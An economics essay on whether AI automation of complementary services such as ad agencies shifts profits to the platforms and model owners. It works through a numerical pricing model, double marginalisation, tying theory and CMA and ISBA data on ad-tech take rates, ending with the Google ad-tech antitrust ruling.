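# Does automating complementary services shift profits to the platforms that own the AI?

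## What the question asks: complements, intermediaries and rents

Many firms sell complements to a product that another company controls. A complement is a good or service that is worth more to a customer when used with another one. Advertising agencies buy space on Google and Facebook for their clients, developers write iPhone apps, and software companies build products on AI models they rent. AI can now do much of this work. Some of the companies that own the AI also own the product being complemented, and they may end up with the money that outside firms used to earn. Whether they do depends on prices and bargaining.

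Suppose a shop sells walking boots and pays an agency £12,000 a month to advertise on Facebook and Instagram, both of which Meta owns. The agency passes £10,000 on to Meta for ad space and keeps £2,000 for choosing the audience, making the pictures, setting the bids and reporting the results. Meta now offers to do most of the agency's work itself. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, the advertiser would supply a budget and either a product image or a web address, and Meta's AI would make the whole ad and target it. In October 2026 Meta also updated its existing AI assistant for advertisers so that it can remember what an advertiser tried last quarter and do more on its own, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*.

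The agency is a complementor, an independent firm that sells a complement to a platform's product. It is also an intermediary, a complementor that connects two sides of a market, here the advertisers and the owner of the space. A developer who writes a chess app is a complementor but not an intermediary. Meta is a platform, a firm that controls a point through which customers and complementors must reach each other. The shop, for example, can get onto Instagram only through Meta. Meta is also a model owner, a firm that controls a leading AI model. These roles can be separate; Anthropic, for example, controls leading models but owns no social network or phone.

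The agency's take rate, the share of a transaction's value that an intermediary or platform keeps, is £2,000 out of £12,000, or one sixth. How long it can keep that rate depends on the shop's outside option, which is what the shop gets if the deal fails. Before Meta's assistant, a shop that fell out with its agency had to find another or learn to run the ads itself. The assistant improves the shop's outside option, so the agency may have to cut its fee even if the shop never switches. But it doesn't improve the shop's bargaining position with Meta, because the shop's alternatives for ad space, such as TikTok, Google or a local newspaper, are the same as before.

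### Revenue, profit and rent

Most of an agency's fees cover staff and other costs, so the fees it loses are not the same as the platform's gain. WPP, the London company that owns Ogilvy, had revenue of £13,550m in 2025, of which £10,176m was left after outside costs billed on to clients, according to WPP's *2025 preliminary results and strategy update*. Staff cost £7,083m, about 70 per cent of what was left. Offices, technology and other expenses took 17 per cent. Operating profit, before write-downs and restructuring, was £1,321m, or 13 per cent. In the first half of 2026 the staff share was 73 per cent, calculated from the figures in WPP's *2026 Interim Results*.

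If the boot shop's agency has the same cost structure, its £2,000 fee covers about £1,390 of wages, £350 of other costs and £260 of profit. Only part of that profit is rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep a firm supplying. If the owners need £200 a month in profit to keep the agency open, the other £60 is rent, and it lasts only if rivals cannot compete it away.

The usual definition of rent is somewhat wider. Furman and Orszag (2015), in *A Firm-Level Perspective on the Role of Rents*, count any return to a factor of production beyond what is needed to keep it in the market, so workers can earn rents too. A media buyer earns one if her employer pays more than any other firm would for the same skill. Rents can also be useful. Patents are designed to give inventors a rent so that inventions are worth attempting.

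Suppose the shop drops the agency and uses Meta's tool, which is free. The agency loses £2,000 of revenue, about £260 of profit and perhaps £60 of rent. Its staff lose about £1,390 of wages, or less once they find other work. The shop saves £2,000. Meta gains only if the shop spends some of the saving on more ads, or if Meta can charge more for ad space.

However, the wages no longer paid are part of a saving that someone will keep, and a platform with enough power over its customers could charge them for all of it. The useful measure is the capture share, the part of the value created by a change that one party keeps as profit. If switching to AI saves £1,600 a month in labour and other inputs, after the cost of running the AI, and Meta's profit rises by £400 a month, Meta's capture share is 25 per cent.

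WPP's recent results suggest that staff bear more of an agency's lost income than shareholders do. Between 2024 and 2025, its revenue net of those billed-on costs fell by £1,183m. Staff costs fell by £678m and operating profit by £386m, and savings on other costs made up the rest. These figures don't measure AI's effect, because part of the drop came from exchange rates and the sale of a public relations business, and WPP attributes much of the remainder to lost clients and lower client spending.

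The form of the contract also affects who gains when AI cuts the hours an agency works. An agency that bills for hours loses income immediately, while one with a fixed fee keeps the saving, at least until the client renegotiates. In a 2022 survey by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, 76 per cent of smaller advertisers had labour-based fee agreements, according to ANA's *Labor-Based Fees Remain Dominant Form Of Agency Compensation*. Among advertisers spending $500 million or more a year, 53 per cent used fixed or output-based fees, up from 5 per cent in 2016.

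### Three arrangements that look alike

People tend to discuss "AI replacing agencies" as one development. There are at least three, and the money moves differently in each.

In the boot shop's case, a platform automates its own complementors, as Meta and Google both do. The platform already controls access to the audience, so its AI only has to be good enough, and it can give the tool away and earn money from the ad space. It can also let other firms' software run the campaigns. In July 2026 Meta let any developer with a Meta app connect an outside AI agent to its advertising system (Levitan and Patel 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*), and Triple Whale, which makes software for online retailers, has connected its own agent this way. Meta still decides which tools the agents can reach and reviews any agency that wants to manage other businesses' data through them.

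The effect is different when a model owner sells AI to intermediaries. WPP reports that it has built tools from Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business into WPP Open, the platform its staff use. The agency keeps the client and buys AI as an input. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation in service industries, a firm that automates saves the payroll of the workers it lets go but spends a larger share of its sales on model usage. Some of the wage bill thus becomes revenue for the model owner, but not all of that revenue is profit, because the model owner has to pay for chips and research.

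Finally, a model owner can enter the intermediaries' business and sell the finished work to the shop. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, counts subscriptions, business seats and metered usage as selling access, but not charging for a completed result. A firm that does both becomes a supplier to its own competitors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models this position, with one provider selling model access to application developers while competing against them with its own application. The concern is that the provider could foreclose rivals by making their access worse without raising the price. The model assumes a single provider, and the paper notes that the incentive weakens where developers can switch models easily.

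One company can occupy several of these positions at once. Google sells both the ad space that WPP's clients want and the AI that WPP uses to buy it. The arrangements are still worth separating because each depends on something different being scarce. Meta needs its audience to be hard to replace. A model owner that sells to agencies needs the same of its model, which is much less certain. A model owner that sells finished campaigns also needs clients to trust it with the work.

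### Where the freed money can go

The shop may keep its £2,000, or it may lose the money to its customers if other boot shops make the same saving and cut their prices. The consulting firm BCG (2026) expects this second outcome in retail, where it thinks competition will pass almost all of the gain to consumers within a few years. *The Reverse Big Push* describes an extreme version of the same mechanism, in which anyone can sell the generic service that a model produces without a specialist team, and competition pushes the service's price down to the cost of using the model.

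The platform may take the gains from automation, through higher prices for ad space or larger ad budgets. If another company supplies the AI, the model's owner may take them. The chip and cloud companies that supply the model owner may also take a share. BCG compares these suppliers to the electric utilities of the early twentieth century, with a claim on the output of every industry that adopts the technology.

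The standard argument for why some complementors survive comes from the economist David Teece. He held that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever controls the assets needed to bring it to market, such as factories or distribution, and that these assets matter most when the invention is easy to copy. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper on specialised AI firms, applies this to AI and repeats Teece's example of EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner and saw others make the money from it. If any decent model can write the boot shop's ads, an agency that the shop trusts and that knows what sold last winter may keep its fee with a smaller staff. Few agencies will be in that position, but those that are could become more profitable.

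Writers disagree about which of these parties holds the scarce layer, the stage of production that rivals cannot easily copy and that therefore earns the rents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) places it in the trained model and the brand, arguing that competition drives down the return on chips because anyone can rent similar ones. The paper presents this rent as an assumption about the future, not an estimate from today's market. BCG says nearly the opposite, that the biggest winners so far supply the physical equipment, while the technology built on it reaches parity within two or three years. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) does not choose a single layer, since one company may own the cloud, the model, the office software and the route to the user. Several competing models can all depend on the same cloud provider, so customers may have many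 models to choose from even when there is very little competition in the cloud services that run them.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that automating complements shifts profits and power to the owners of the AI combines five premises, each of which could be false while the others hold.

1. AI makes the complement cheap. The history of ad technology, where software took over much of the buying long ago, tests whether automation lowers what intermediaries keep.
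2. The platform or the model stays scarce. The AI market of late 2026 tests this for model owners, above all the price and quality of rival models, including open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run.
3. The owner of the scarce thing can raise its price or its take rate. App-store commissions test this, as does what happens to ad prices when agencies grow stronger or advertisers bypass them.
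4. Rivals, users and regulators do not undo the gain. Studies of platforms that began selling what their partners already sold test this, together with the record of model owners that compete with their own customers.
5. The profits turn into lasting power. What the owners do with the money tests this, in particular whether it buys control over things that others cannot do without.

The claim about profits depends only on the first four. The fifth links a large income to a concentration of power, and many firms have had large incomes without that power.

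For model owners, premises 1 and 2 are in tension, because the progress that makes an agency's work cheap may also make competing models much alike, and so cheap too. Platforms look safer, because better AI does not create a second Instagram, but they are not entirely safe. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) grants that AI agents and large platforms can serve users well together, with the agent finding a product and the platform taking the payment, but argues that they remain rivals over discovery, ranking and customer retention. If people start asking another company's assistant which boots to buy, Meta's audience is worth less to the shop, even if the ad costs less to make.

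## Why a cheaper complement can raise a platform's profit

The boot shop compares the total cost of a month's advertising with what the advertising brings in. It doesn't matter to the shop how the £12,000 is split between Meta and the agency, so if the agency's part shrinks, Meta can charge more for space and the shop will still buy. A platform can therefore profit from a cheaper complement that it neither makes nor sells. How much it profits depends on who else can charge more.

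### One market, six arrangements

Suppose every ad campaign needs one unit of ad space from a platform and one unit of work from an agency. Advertisers care only about the total price P, which is the price of the space plus the agency's fee, and they buy Q = 100 − P campaigns. The space costs the platform nothing to supply. Automation cuts the cost of the agency's work from 20 to 5 per campaign.

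If many agencies compete, their fee stays at 20, which covers their costs and the profit they need to stay open. A platform that charges p for space then sells 80 − p campaigns and earns p(80 − p). Its profit is highest at p = 40, where the total price is 60, sales are 40 and profit is 1,600. With this demand, user surplus, the total difference between what advertisers would have paid and what they do pay, is Q²/2, or 800.

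Now AI does the work at a cost of 5, and several firms can supply it. The platform earns p(95 − p), which is largest at p = 47.5. Its profit rises to 2,256 and the total price falls to 52.5. If the platform owns the AI instead, it sets the total price P and earns (P − 5)(100 − P). The best price is still 52.5, and the profit is still 2,256.

The calculation changes when a single firm supplies the complement and sets its fee, a, to maximise its own profit. The platform's best price, p, is (100 − a)/2, and the supplier's best fee is (100 + c − p)/2, where c is its cost. Solving the two together gives each firm a margin of (100 − c)/3, and the number of campaigns is also (100 − c)/3. With an agency at cost 20 they earn 711 each, and with an AI supplier at cost 5 they earn 1,003 each. If rivals can copy the platform as well as the AI, both prices fall to cost and nobody earns a profit.

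| Supplier of the complement | Total price | Campaigns sold | Platform's profit | Supplier's profit | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing agencies, cost 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| One powerful agency, cost 20 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 711 | 711 | 356 |
| The platform's own AI, cost 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 2,256 | – | 1,128 |
| Competing AI suppliers, cost 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 2,256 | 0 | 1,128 |
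| One monopoly AI supplier, cost 5 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 1,003 | 1,003 | 501 |
| Competing AI suppliers, cost 5, and competing platforms | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 4,513 |

Replacing competitive agencies with competitive AI creates 984 of value. The platform keeps 656, a capture share of two thirds, and advertisers get the rest. The pass-through, the share of a change in cost or fee that reaches the final price, is one half, because the total price falls by 7.5 when the cost falls by 15. This fraction comes from the straight-line demand and would differ for other demand curves. The agencies lose 800 in revenue but no rent, because competition had already reduced their rent to zero.

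The platform does even better if the agency it sheds was powerful. Its profit then rises from 711 to 2,256. Competition among agencies would have produced 889 of that gain, more than half, even if the work had still cost 20.

The platform's profit falls from 1,600 with expensive but competing agencies to 1,003 with cheap AI from a monopoly supplier. Even if the AI cost nothing to run, the platform would earn only 1,111, so no cut in running costs can make up for the supplier's market power.

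### Double marginalisation

The example with two powerful firms goes back to *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838, reprinted 2008), in which the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined that copper and zinc had no use except to make brass, and that a different monopolist sold each. He proved that brass would cost more than if the two merged. Its price satisfies 2F(P) + F′(P)(P − c) = 0, where F is demand, F′ is its slope and c is the total unit cost. If the firms merge, the 2 becomes a 1. With the demand and the agency cost used above, the total price is 73.3 without a merger and 60 with one. Cournot also showed that the two firms' profits are equal when unit costs are constant, as they are in the table.

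Economists now call this double marginalisation. When two firms with market power each add a margin, the total price is higher and total profit is lower. The platform and the powerful agency together earn 1,422, less than the 1,600 the platform earns alone, and advertisers are also worse off.

When each firm sets its margin, it ignores the sales the other firm loses as a result. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, uses an example to show why neither firm would fix this alone. One firm has a monopoly on peanut butter and another on jelly, and customers always buy the two together. Each firm sells 2 million jars at $4 that cost $2 to make, so it earns $4 million. If both cut their price to $3.60, each would sell 2.6 million jars and earn $4.16 million. But if the jelly maker alone cut its price to $3.20, giving customers the same total saving, it would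 earn only $3.12 million.

Cournot also found that the price keeps rising as the number of separate monopolies grows. If a third firm with negligible costs joins the ad market, say as the only one able to measure whether an ad worked, the total price rises to 80 and each of the three firms earns 400.

This analysis assumes that each firm posts a price and the buyer pays the sum. In a model by Spulber (2016), sellers of complementary inputs instead bargain over supply contracts with the firms that buy them, and output matches what a single seller of the whole bundle would choose. Large advertisers and agencies do bargain with platforms, so the table probably overstates the waste for them. A powerful agency would still take some of the profit the platform could otherwise earn.

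### Commoditising the complement

Software companies have made a strategy out of this. Spolsky (2002), in *Strategy Letter V*, put it as a rule: smart companies try to commoditise their products' complements, meaning that they try to bring about a market in which many sellers offer indistinguishable goods at close to cost. (The idea was not new, since Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had discussed it at length in their 1999 book *Information Rules*, as *Laws of Tech* points out.)

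Spolsky's best example is Microsoft. When it licensed an operating system to IBM for the first PC, it made sure the licence was not exclusive, so it could sell the same system to Compaq and the many other firms that copied IBM's machine. Competition among those firms lowered the price of a PC, so more people bought PCs, and each one needed an operating system. Microsoft made no PCs, just as the platform in the fourth row of the table owns no AI.

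Sun Microsystems is his example of a company that got this wrong. Sun sold hardware, so giving away software made sense. But it also promoted Java, which lets a program run on any make of machine, and so helped make its own hardware a commodity. A company that commoditises both its product and the complement ends up in the last row of the table, where users gain everything.

These cases are weak evidence that companies can deliberately raise their profits by making a complement cheaper, because it is easy to see a strategy in them afterwards. Spolsky says IBM published the PC's interfaces to create a cheap market in add-ins, but Farrell and Weiser (2002), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, think IBM chose an open design "perhaps almost by accident". Spolsky admits that Netscape's managers, who gave away their browser to sell servers, may not have had a strategy.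 A cheaper complement can raise a company's profit even if nobody planned it.

Some complements are also hard to commoditise. Spolsky points to switching costs, the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier. A free rival to Microsoft Office did not make office software a commodity, because people had learned Office and switching was inconvenient. An ad tool that keeps a record of what the boot shop tried last quarter has the same advantage over an equally capable tool without that record. The table's assumption that competing AI suppliers sell interchangeable products is therefore an idealisation.

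Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, approached the question from the inventor's side. His framework, restated in *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, has three parts. The first is the "appropriability regime", meaning how well the nature of the technology and the law protect an invention from copying. The second is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, and the third is who holds the complementary assets needed to bring the invention to market.

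The table shows an extreme case, in which the owner of those assets profits from an invention it did not make. Competing AI suppliers cut the cost of a campaign by three quarters but earn nothing from it, while the platform earns an extra 656. If one supplier can keep its AI from being copied, that supplier earns 1,003.

Ad space and the AI are complements, so the result also holds in reverse. If there were one AI supplier and many platforms that advertisers regarded as equivalent, the AI supplier would earn the 2,256 and the platforms would earn nothing. The rent goes to whichever layer is scarce, so owning the AI matters to the platform only if the AI is the scarce layer or might become so.

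### The one-monopoly-profit argument

A platform that can earn 2,256 without owning the AI seems to have no reason to take over its complementors' business. From the 1950s on, Chicago School economists and lawyers, who were sceptical of antitrust intervention, argued more generally that a monopolist gains nothing by extending its monopoly to a competitive complement, because there is only one monopoly profit, which it can already earn through its own price.

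Suppose the platform buys every agency in the example, the work still costs 20, and the platform raises the agency fee to 30. To keep selling 40 campaigns, it has to cut the price of space from 40 to 30. It then makes 1,200 on space and 400 on agency work, the same 1,600 as before. If it leaves the price of space at 40, the total price is 70, so it sells 30 campaigns and earns 1,500. At a total price of P, its profit is (P − 20)(100 − P), however it divides P between the two bills.

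Monopolising the complement can even reduce the platform's profit. Farrell and Weiser imagine a games console whose owner faces no rival. The games are worth $100 to each buyer of the console if independent developers compete, but only $70 if one firm controls them, because there are fewer games or they cost more. An owner that took over the games market and made $20 per buyer on games would have to cut the console's price by $30, leaving it $10 worse off per buyer. But if it could add games of its own that raised the value to $105, and broke even on them, it would gain. A platform that can do agency work for 5 when agencies need 20 would gain in the same way. The argument therefore implies that a platform will enter the complementary market when it can do the job better or more cheaply.

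The economist Michael Whinston later proved the argument under certain conditions. *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) summarises the proof. Suppose a monopolist ties its product to a complement, selling one only to customers who also take the other, and charges its best price, P*, for the pair. It could instead sell the complement at cost, c, and its own product at P* − c. Customers who buy both from the monopolist would pay the same as before. Customers who prefer a rival's better complement could buy it, and the monopolist would still collect its full margin. So untying never reduces its profit. The proof assumes that customers use the two goods in fixed proportions, that nobody has a use for the complement without the monopolist's product, and that there is only one period.

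How far the conditions hold in practice has long been disputed. Farrell and Weiser report that American antitrust law has broadly treated the argument as the rule and departures from it as limited exceptions. In *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory*, Elhauge (2009) argues that tying by a firm with market power generally raises its profits and harms buyers unless the tying also brings savings, even when most of the second market stays open to rivals. Four of the argument's premises matter most for the platforms in this dispute.

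### Where the argument fails

The complement may not be competitive to begin with. Taking over the powerful agency raises the platform's profit from 711 to 1,600 even with the cost still at 20, and it more than doubles user surplus, from 356 to 800. In this exception, the platform has a strong reason to take over the agency, and advertisers benefit too.

A second exception arises when the platform can't charge the price it wants. Farrell and Weiser call this Baxter's Law, after the official who championed the break-up of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Regulators held down the price of AT&T's local calls, but the company could rent out telephones at inflated prices. The high rents put some people off having a line, but this mattered little to AT&T when it could not earn much on the line. In the ad example, suppose a regulator caps the price of space at 25 while competing agencies charge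 20. The platform sells 55 campaigns and earns 1,375. If it takes over the agency work and charges 35 for it, the total price returns to 60 and the profit to 1,600. User surplus drops from 1,513 to 800.

If people expect a service to be free, its price is in effect capped at zero. The owner cannot raise the price when the complements improve, and may have to sell the complements to earn anything.

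Prices that can't go below zero cause a different problem, which Carlton and Waldman explain with software upgrades. Suppose an independent firm makes a better word processor than the platform does. Whoever sells a customer the first version will probably sell the upgrade too, because switching is a nuisance. If firms could pay customers to take the first version, they would bid away the upgrade profits, and the platform could collect them by charging a higher price. But paying people to take software attracts people who only want the money, so the price stops at zero and the independent firm keeps the upgrade profits. The platform then has a reason to tie in its own inferior word processor and make the first sale itself.

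Price discrimination, charging customers different amounts according to what they will pay, gives the platform another motive. In the example, an advertiser who would pay 95 for a campaign pays 60, like everyone else. Farrell and Weiser note that a seller may be able to identify its customers more easily through the complement than through the platform itself, and a tool that sets budgets and bids for thousands of shops would reveal a good deal about what each will spend. A platform that knew every advertiser's top price would earn 3,200 when the work costs 20 and 4,513 when it costs 5, and would leave advertisers no surplus. No real platform comes close to this. Price discrimination can also help some customers, since it brings in buyers whom a single price would exclude. But the platform has to control the complement to price this way. Farrell and Weiser suspect this was why cable companies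 were unwilling to let customers stream video over their lines, since streaming threatened the high markups on premium channels.

The remaining exception concerns complements that could grow into rivals, and for AI it may be the most important. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) models a monopolist over two periods. In the first, another firm can make only the complement. In the second, that firm could also enter the monopolist's own market, but it has to pay a cost to enter each market. Tying keeps it from selling complements in the first period. Without that income, entry may no longer be worth the cost, and the monopoly survives. The monopolist may lose money in the first period by turning away a better complement. In the ad example, a perfect copy of the platform would eliminate its earnings of 1,600 a month, so the platform could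 afford to give up a lot to prevent one.

Microsoft's treatment of Netscape is the standard case of a platform acting against a complement that threatened it. Netscape's browser was a complement to Windows, but programmers could also write software to run on the browser instead, which would have made the operating system matter less. The trial court found that Microsoft saw this threat and set out to exclude Netscape, and the appeal court agreed. Complementors can become rivals because they know the market and already have customers in it. When American regulators dropped rules that had kept film and television studios out of network broadcasting, the studios soon created three new networks. Similarly, an assistant that begins by buying ads for the boot shop could end up choosing which boots its own users see.

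We can't tell from prices alone which of these motives a platform has. With its own AI at cost 5, the platform earns 2,256 whether it charges 5 for the tool and 47.5 for the ad space, or gives the tool away and charges 52.5 for the space. But an independent toolmaker with the same cost can stay in business only in the first case. Carlton and Waldman call a free complement with a more expensive core product a "virtual tie", and show that it sometimes protects a monopoly as effectively as a contract would. Meta's free ad tool is equally consistent with protecting a monopoly and with wanting advertisers to have a cheap tool so that they buy more space.

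### Squeezing complementors, or leaving them alone

Someone has to invest before a complement gets cheaper, and perhaps no one will if the platform takes too much of the return. *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) models a monopolist of one component and independent firms that spend on research to improve the other. In the model, the best independent firm earns a margin equal to its lead over the second best. If the best ad tool is worth 30 more to an advertiser than a basic one, and the second best is worth 10 more, the maker of the best tool keeps 20. If the platform then develops a tool worth 25 more than the basic one and offers it at cost, the maker of the best tool keeps only 5. The platform adds the other 15 to the price of its ad space, even though no advertiser uses its tool.

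Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. In a price squeeze, the platform sells an inferior tool below cost to force the maker of the better tool to cut its price. Alternatively, it sets the price of space first, at a level that leaves the toolmaker almost nothing. It can also require complementors to charge low prices as a condition of access.

In their research example, two developers each try for an improvement worth 1 to users. With the cost parameter set at one half, two independent developers each spend enough to have a one-in-three chance of success. If the platform buys one of them, it raises that developer's chance to one in two, and the other developer cuts its spending, which lowers its chance to one in four. The joint profit of the platform and the developer it buys rises from 0.22 to 0.25, while total surplus (all profits plus user gains) falls from 0.33 to 0.31.

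That is a small loss, and it depends on demand that doesn't respond to price. When demand does respond, a squeeze also makes the whole product cheaper for users, and the platform may do too much research or too little. What holds in both versions is that the monopolist does not want to shut independents out, and usually gains by helping them. (Farrell and Katz assume that nobody can enter the monopolist's own market, so their platform has no reason to fear a future Netscape.)

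A platform's power to squeeze developers can reduce its own profit. Suppose independent developers would have to spend money on a tool that cuts the cost of a campaign from 20 to 5. If they expect the platform to take the whole benefit, they won't spend it, and the platform earns 1,600 instead of 2,256. The platform would do better to promise them some of the extra 656. But once the tool exists, it earns more by breaking the promise, and Farrell and Katz assume that no contract could enforce it.

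Farrell and Weiser argue that a platform may gain by staying out of the complement altogether, because complementors find it easier to trust a firm with no tool of its own. They cite Palm, which made handheld computers and put its operating system into a separate company partly to reassure the other manufacturers that licensed it. They also cite AT&T, which may have spun off its equipment maker Lucent because Lucent's customers competed with the rest of AT&T. Staying out is most profitable when complementors have ideas the platform wouldn't have had, when the platform is free to set its own price, and when the complementors are unlikely to become rivals. In Farrell and Weiser's experience, businesspeople often find it counterintuitive to help outsiders compete with their own divisions.

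Regulation can also discourage a platform from opening up. Farrell and Weiser describe a firm that could make $10 per customer by monopolising applications, and that thinks open competition is equally likely to add $5 or $12 to the value of its platform. The firm would like to open, find out which it is, and close again if the gain is only $5. If the law punishes closing more harshly than never having opened, the firm stays closed, because a sure $10 is better than an average of $8.50.

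Meta has let in outside AI agents, as a platform would if it wanted others to make its ad space cheaper to use. But it also controls which tools those agents can reach, and it would need that control for a later squeeze.

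## Take rates: what ad-tech intermediaries keep

Advertising has already been through one wave of automation, so its history is a test of the first premise, that software makes the complement cheap. In the early days of the web, publishers (the owners of websites and apps) sold most of their ad space by negotiating with advertisers and agencies. Software now auctions most of it, one ad at a time, while the page loads. *Appendix M*, part of a study that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in 2020, describes how specialist firms formed a chain to run these auctions. In 2019 that chain kept about 35p of every pound that advertisers spent through it in Britain.

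### What a take rate measures

An intermediary's take rate is the share it keeps of the money that reaches it, which may be less than the advertiser paid. If an advertiser spends £1 and an exchange receives 80p of it and passes on 64p, the exchange's take rate is 20 per cent, but it keeps only 16 per cent of what the advertiser spent. People can therefore quote either figure for the same fee.

An intermediary can have a high take rate and earn no rent. If one buying tool keeps 40p of each pound advertisers spend and uses 38p of it for campaign staff, data and servers, while another keeps 10p and spends 2p, the second makes four times as much profit. A company that sells ads on its own pages has no take rate, however much it charges, because it has no publisher to pay.

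Take rates also leave out what the intermediary does to the price. In the summer of 2019 Google ran a randomised trial in which its systems ignored third-party cookies, the files that let advertisers follow a person from site to site, for half of a sample of ads. Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues, who worked on the CMA's study, estimate that this cut publishers' revenue from the affected ads by about 70 per cent. A newspaper would rather have 65p of a pound than the whole of 30p. (The trial overstates the benefit to publishers as a group, since advertisers could still buy targeted ads everywhere else while it ran.)

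### One pound from advertiser to newspaper

When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, several exchanges, called supply-side platforms, offer the ad space to buying tools, called demand-side platforms. Each buying tool works out what the space is worth to its advertisers and sends a bid. The exchanges rank the bids and pass the winners to the publisher's ad server, which compares them with any deals the newspaper has already made and picks the ad. For the advertiser, an agency plans the campaign, and the advertiser's ad server stores the ad and counts how often it appears.

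The CMA could legally require these firms to provide data. For *Appendix R*, its analysis of their fees, it collected 2019 totals from 12 buying tools, nine exchanges and eight ad networks, and fee estimates from five agency groups. Applying its averages one after another gives the following split.

| Who handles the money | Average fee | Kept from the advertiser's pound |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 5% of the client's spending | 5p |
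| Advertiser's ad server | about 3% of total spending | 3p |
| Buying tool, with the data fees it collects for others | 16% of what it receives | 15p |
| Exchange | 16% of what it receives | 12p |
| Publisher | – | 65p |

The publisher's ad server also charges between 0 and 5 per cent of spending, which hardly changes the total at the low end.

The agency, the part of the chain that depends most on people, keeps only 5p, while the software firms keep 30p. The 5 per cent is the least certain figure in the table, because agencies charge for many services together and had to estimate how much of the fee was for these ads. It also comes from clients of very large groups such as WPP and Omnicom. The one sixth of the bill that the boot shop's agency keeps is probably more typical for a small client. But for a big advertiser in this market, an AI that did all the agency's work for free would save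 about a twentieth of the budget.

Some publishers instead use an ad network, which gathers ad space from many sites and matches it with its own advertisers, doing the work of both a buying tool and an exchange. Ad networks kept 34 per cent on average, and none kept less than 25 per cent. A separate buying tool and exchange charging average fees would together keep 28 per cent.

Google operates at every stage, and publishers suspected it of taking a further, hidden cut. Google Ads, its buying tool for smaller advertisers, runs an auction among its own customers, then bids for the winner in AdX, Google's exchange, and keeps the difference between the two prices. Some publishers bought their own ad space through Google Ads to see how much of the money came back, and some concluded that Google was keeping around 70 per cent, but they couldn't match the ads they had bought to the ads that ran.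 The CMA could see both ends of each transaction in Google's records of its open auctions for UK web traffic from 8 to 15 March 2020. Google Ads alone kept 12 per cent on average, and Google Ads and AdX together kept 30 per cent, so AdX took about a fifth of the remaining 88 per cent.

Google's total take ranged from 15 to 35 per cent across ten large publishers, and the Google Ads part ranged from minus 5 to 19 per cent. This part can be negative because Google Ads often charges advertisers only when someone clicks but pays the publisher for every ad shown. If too few people click, Google loses money on the space. Part of its margin is therefore compensation for this risk, and the take rate doesn't show how much is compensation and how much is rent.

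The CMA concluded that Google's fees were broadly in line with its rivals'. AdSense and AdMob, Google's networks for small sites and for apps, kept 30 to 40 per cent, as other ad networks did.

### Following the same money from the other end

ISBA, the British advertisers' trade body, hired the accountants PwC to trace individual ads through the supply chain. Their first study, from 2020, covered 15 advertisers, 12 publishers and about £100 million of spending. Publishers received 51 per cent of the money. PwC could not trace another 15 per cent from one firm's records to the next, and called it the "unknown delta". It could have been undisclosed fees, resale between intermediaries, currency conversion or bad data.

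*Programmatic Advertising's "Unknown Delta" Drops to Three Percent in Second ISBA/PwC Study* (Cross-Kovoor, 2023) gives the latest figures, which cover nine months of 2022. Publishers received 65 per cent of spending, 14 points more than in the first study, and the unknown part fell to 3 per cent. Nearly all of the publishers' gain came from the fall in the unknown part, as the fees that PwC could attribute fell only from 34 to 32 per cent of spending. The CMA, working from the intermediaries' own accounts, had already put publishers' share at 65 per cent for 2019.

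Neither study used a random sample of the market. Mi3, an Australian trade publication, reported critics' complaint that the firms in the second study still could not match 96 per cent of ads from end to end. Better record-keeping was one reason for the improvement, so some of it may reflect better data rather than higher income for anyone.

In America the ANA followed $123 million of spending by 21 companies and found that only 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying tool effectively reached a consumer. Transaction costs, mostly the fees of buying tools and exchanges, took 29 cents. The other 35 cents went on ads that nobody could see, fake traffic, ads the study couldn't measure and sites that exist only to carry advertising. The owners of those sites do get paid, so this spending is waste for the advertiser but not part of any intermediary's take rate. People often misquote the study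 as if intermediaries kept all 64 cents that didn't reach a consumer.

The British studies and the American one put the identifiable cost of the software chain at around 30 per cent, though they measure it differently. None found the fall in cost one might expect after software replaced negotiation.

### United States v. Google

The American government sued Google over this chain in 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the open-web markets for ad exchanges and publisher ad servers. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). AdX's fee had stayed at about 20 per cent for more than a decade, and she treated this as evidence of monopoly power. The government lost the rest of its case. Google said in a statement carried by The Current, a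 trade publication, that the court had found that its advertiser tools and acquisitions did not harm competition.

The CMA's account of ad auctions helps to explain how AdX kept its position. Publishers' ad servers used to approach exchanges one at a time, in order of what each had paid on average. From 2007 the ad server DFP, which Google bought the following year, let only AdX bid live against those averages. If another exchange averaged £1 per thousand ads but would have paid £3 for a particular reader, AdX could win that reader with a bid just above £1. In 2015 publishers began to use header bidding, a piece of code on the page that lets all the other exchanges bid at once. Google's ad server set the best header bid as the floor price and then let AdX try to beat it, an advantage the trade called "last look". The CMA thought that Google had preserved this advantage by staying out of header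 bidding, but did not think that Google had deliberately designed it.

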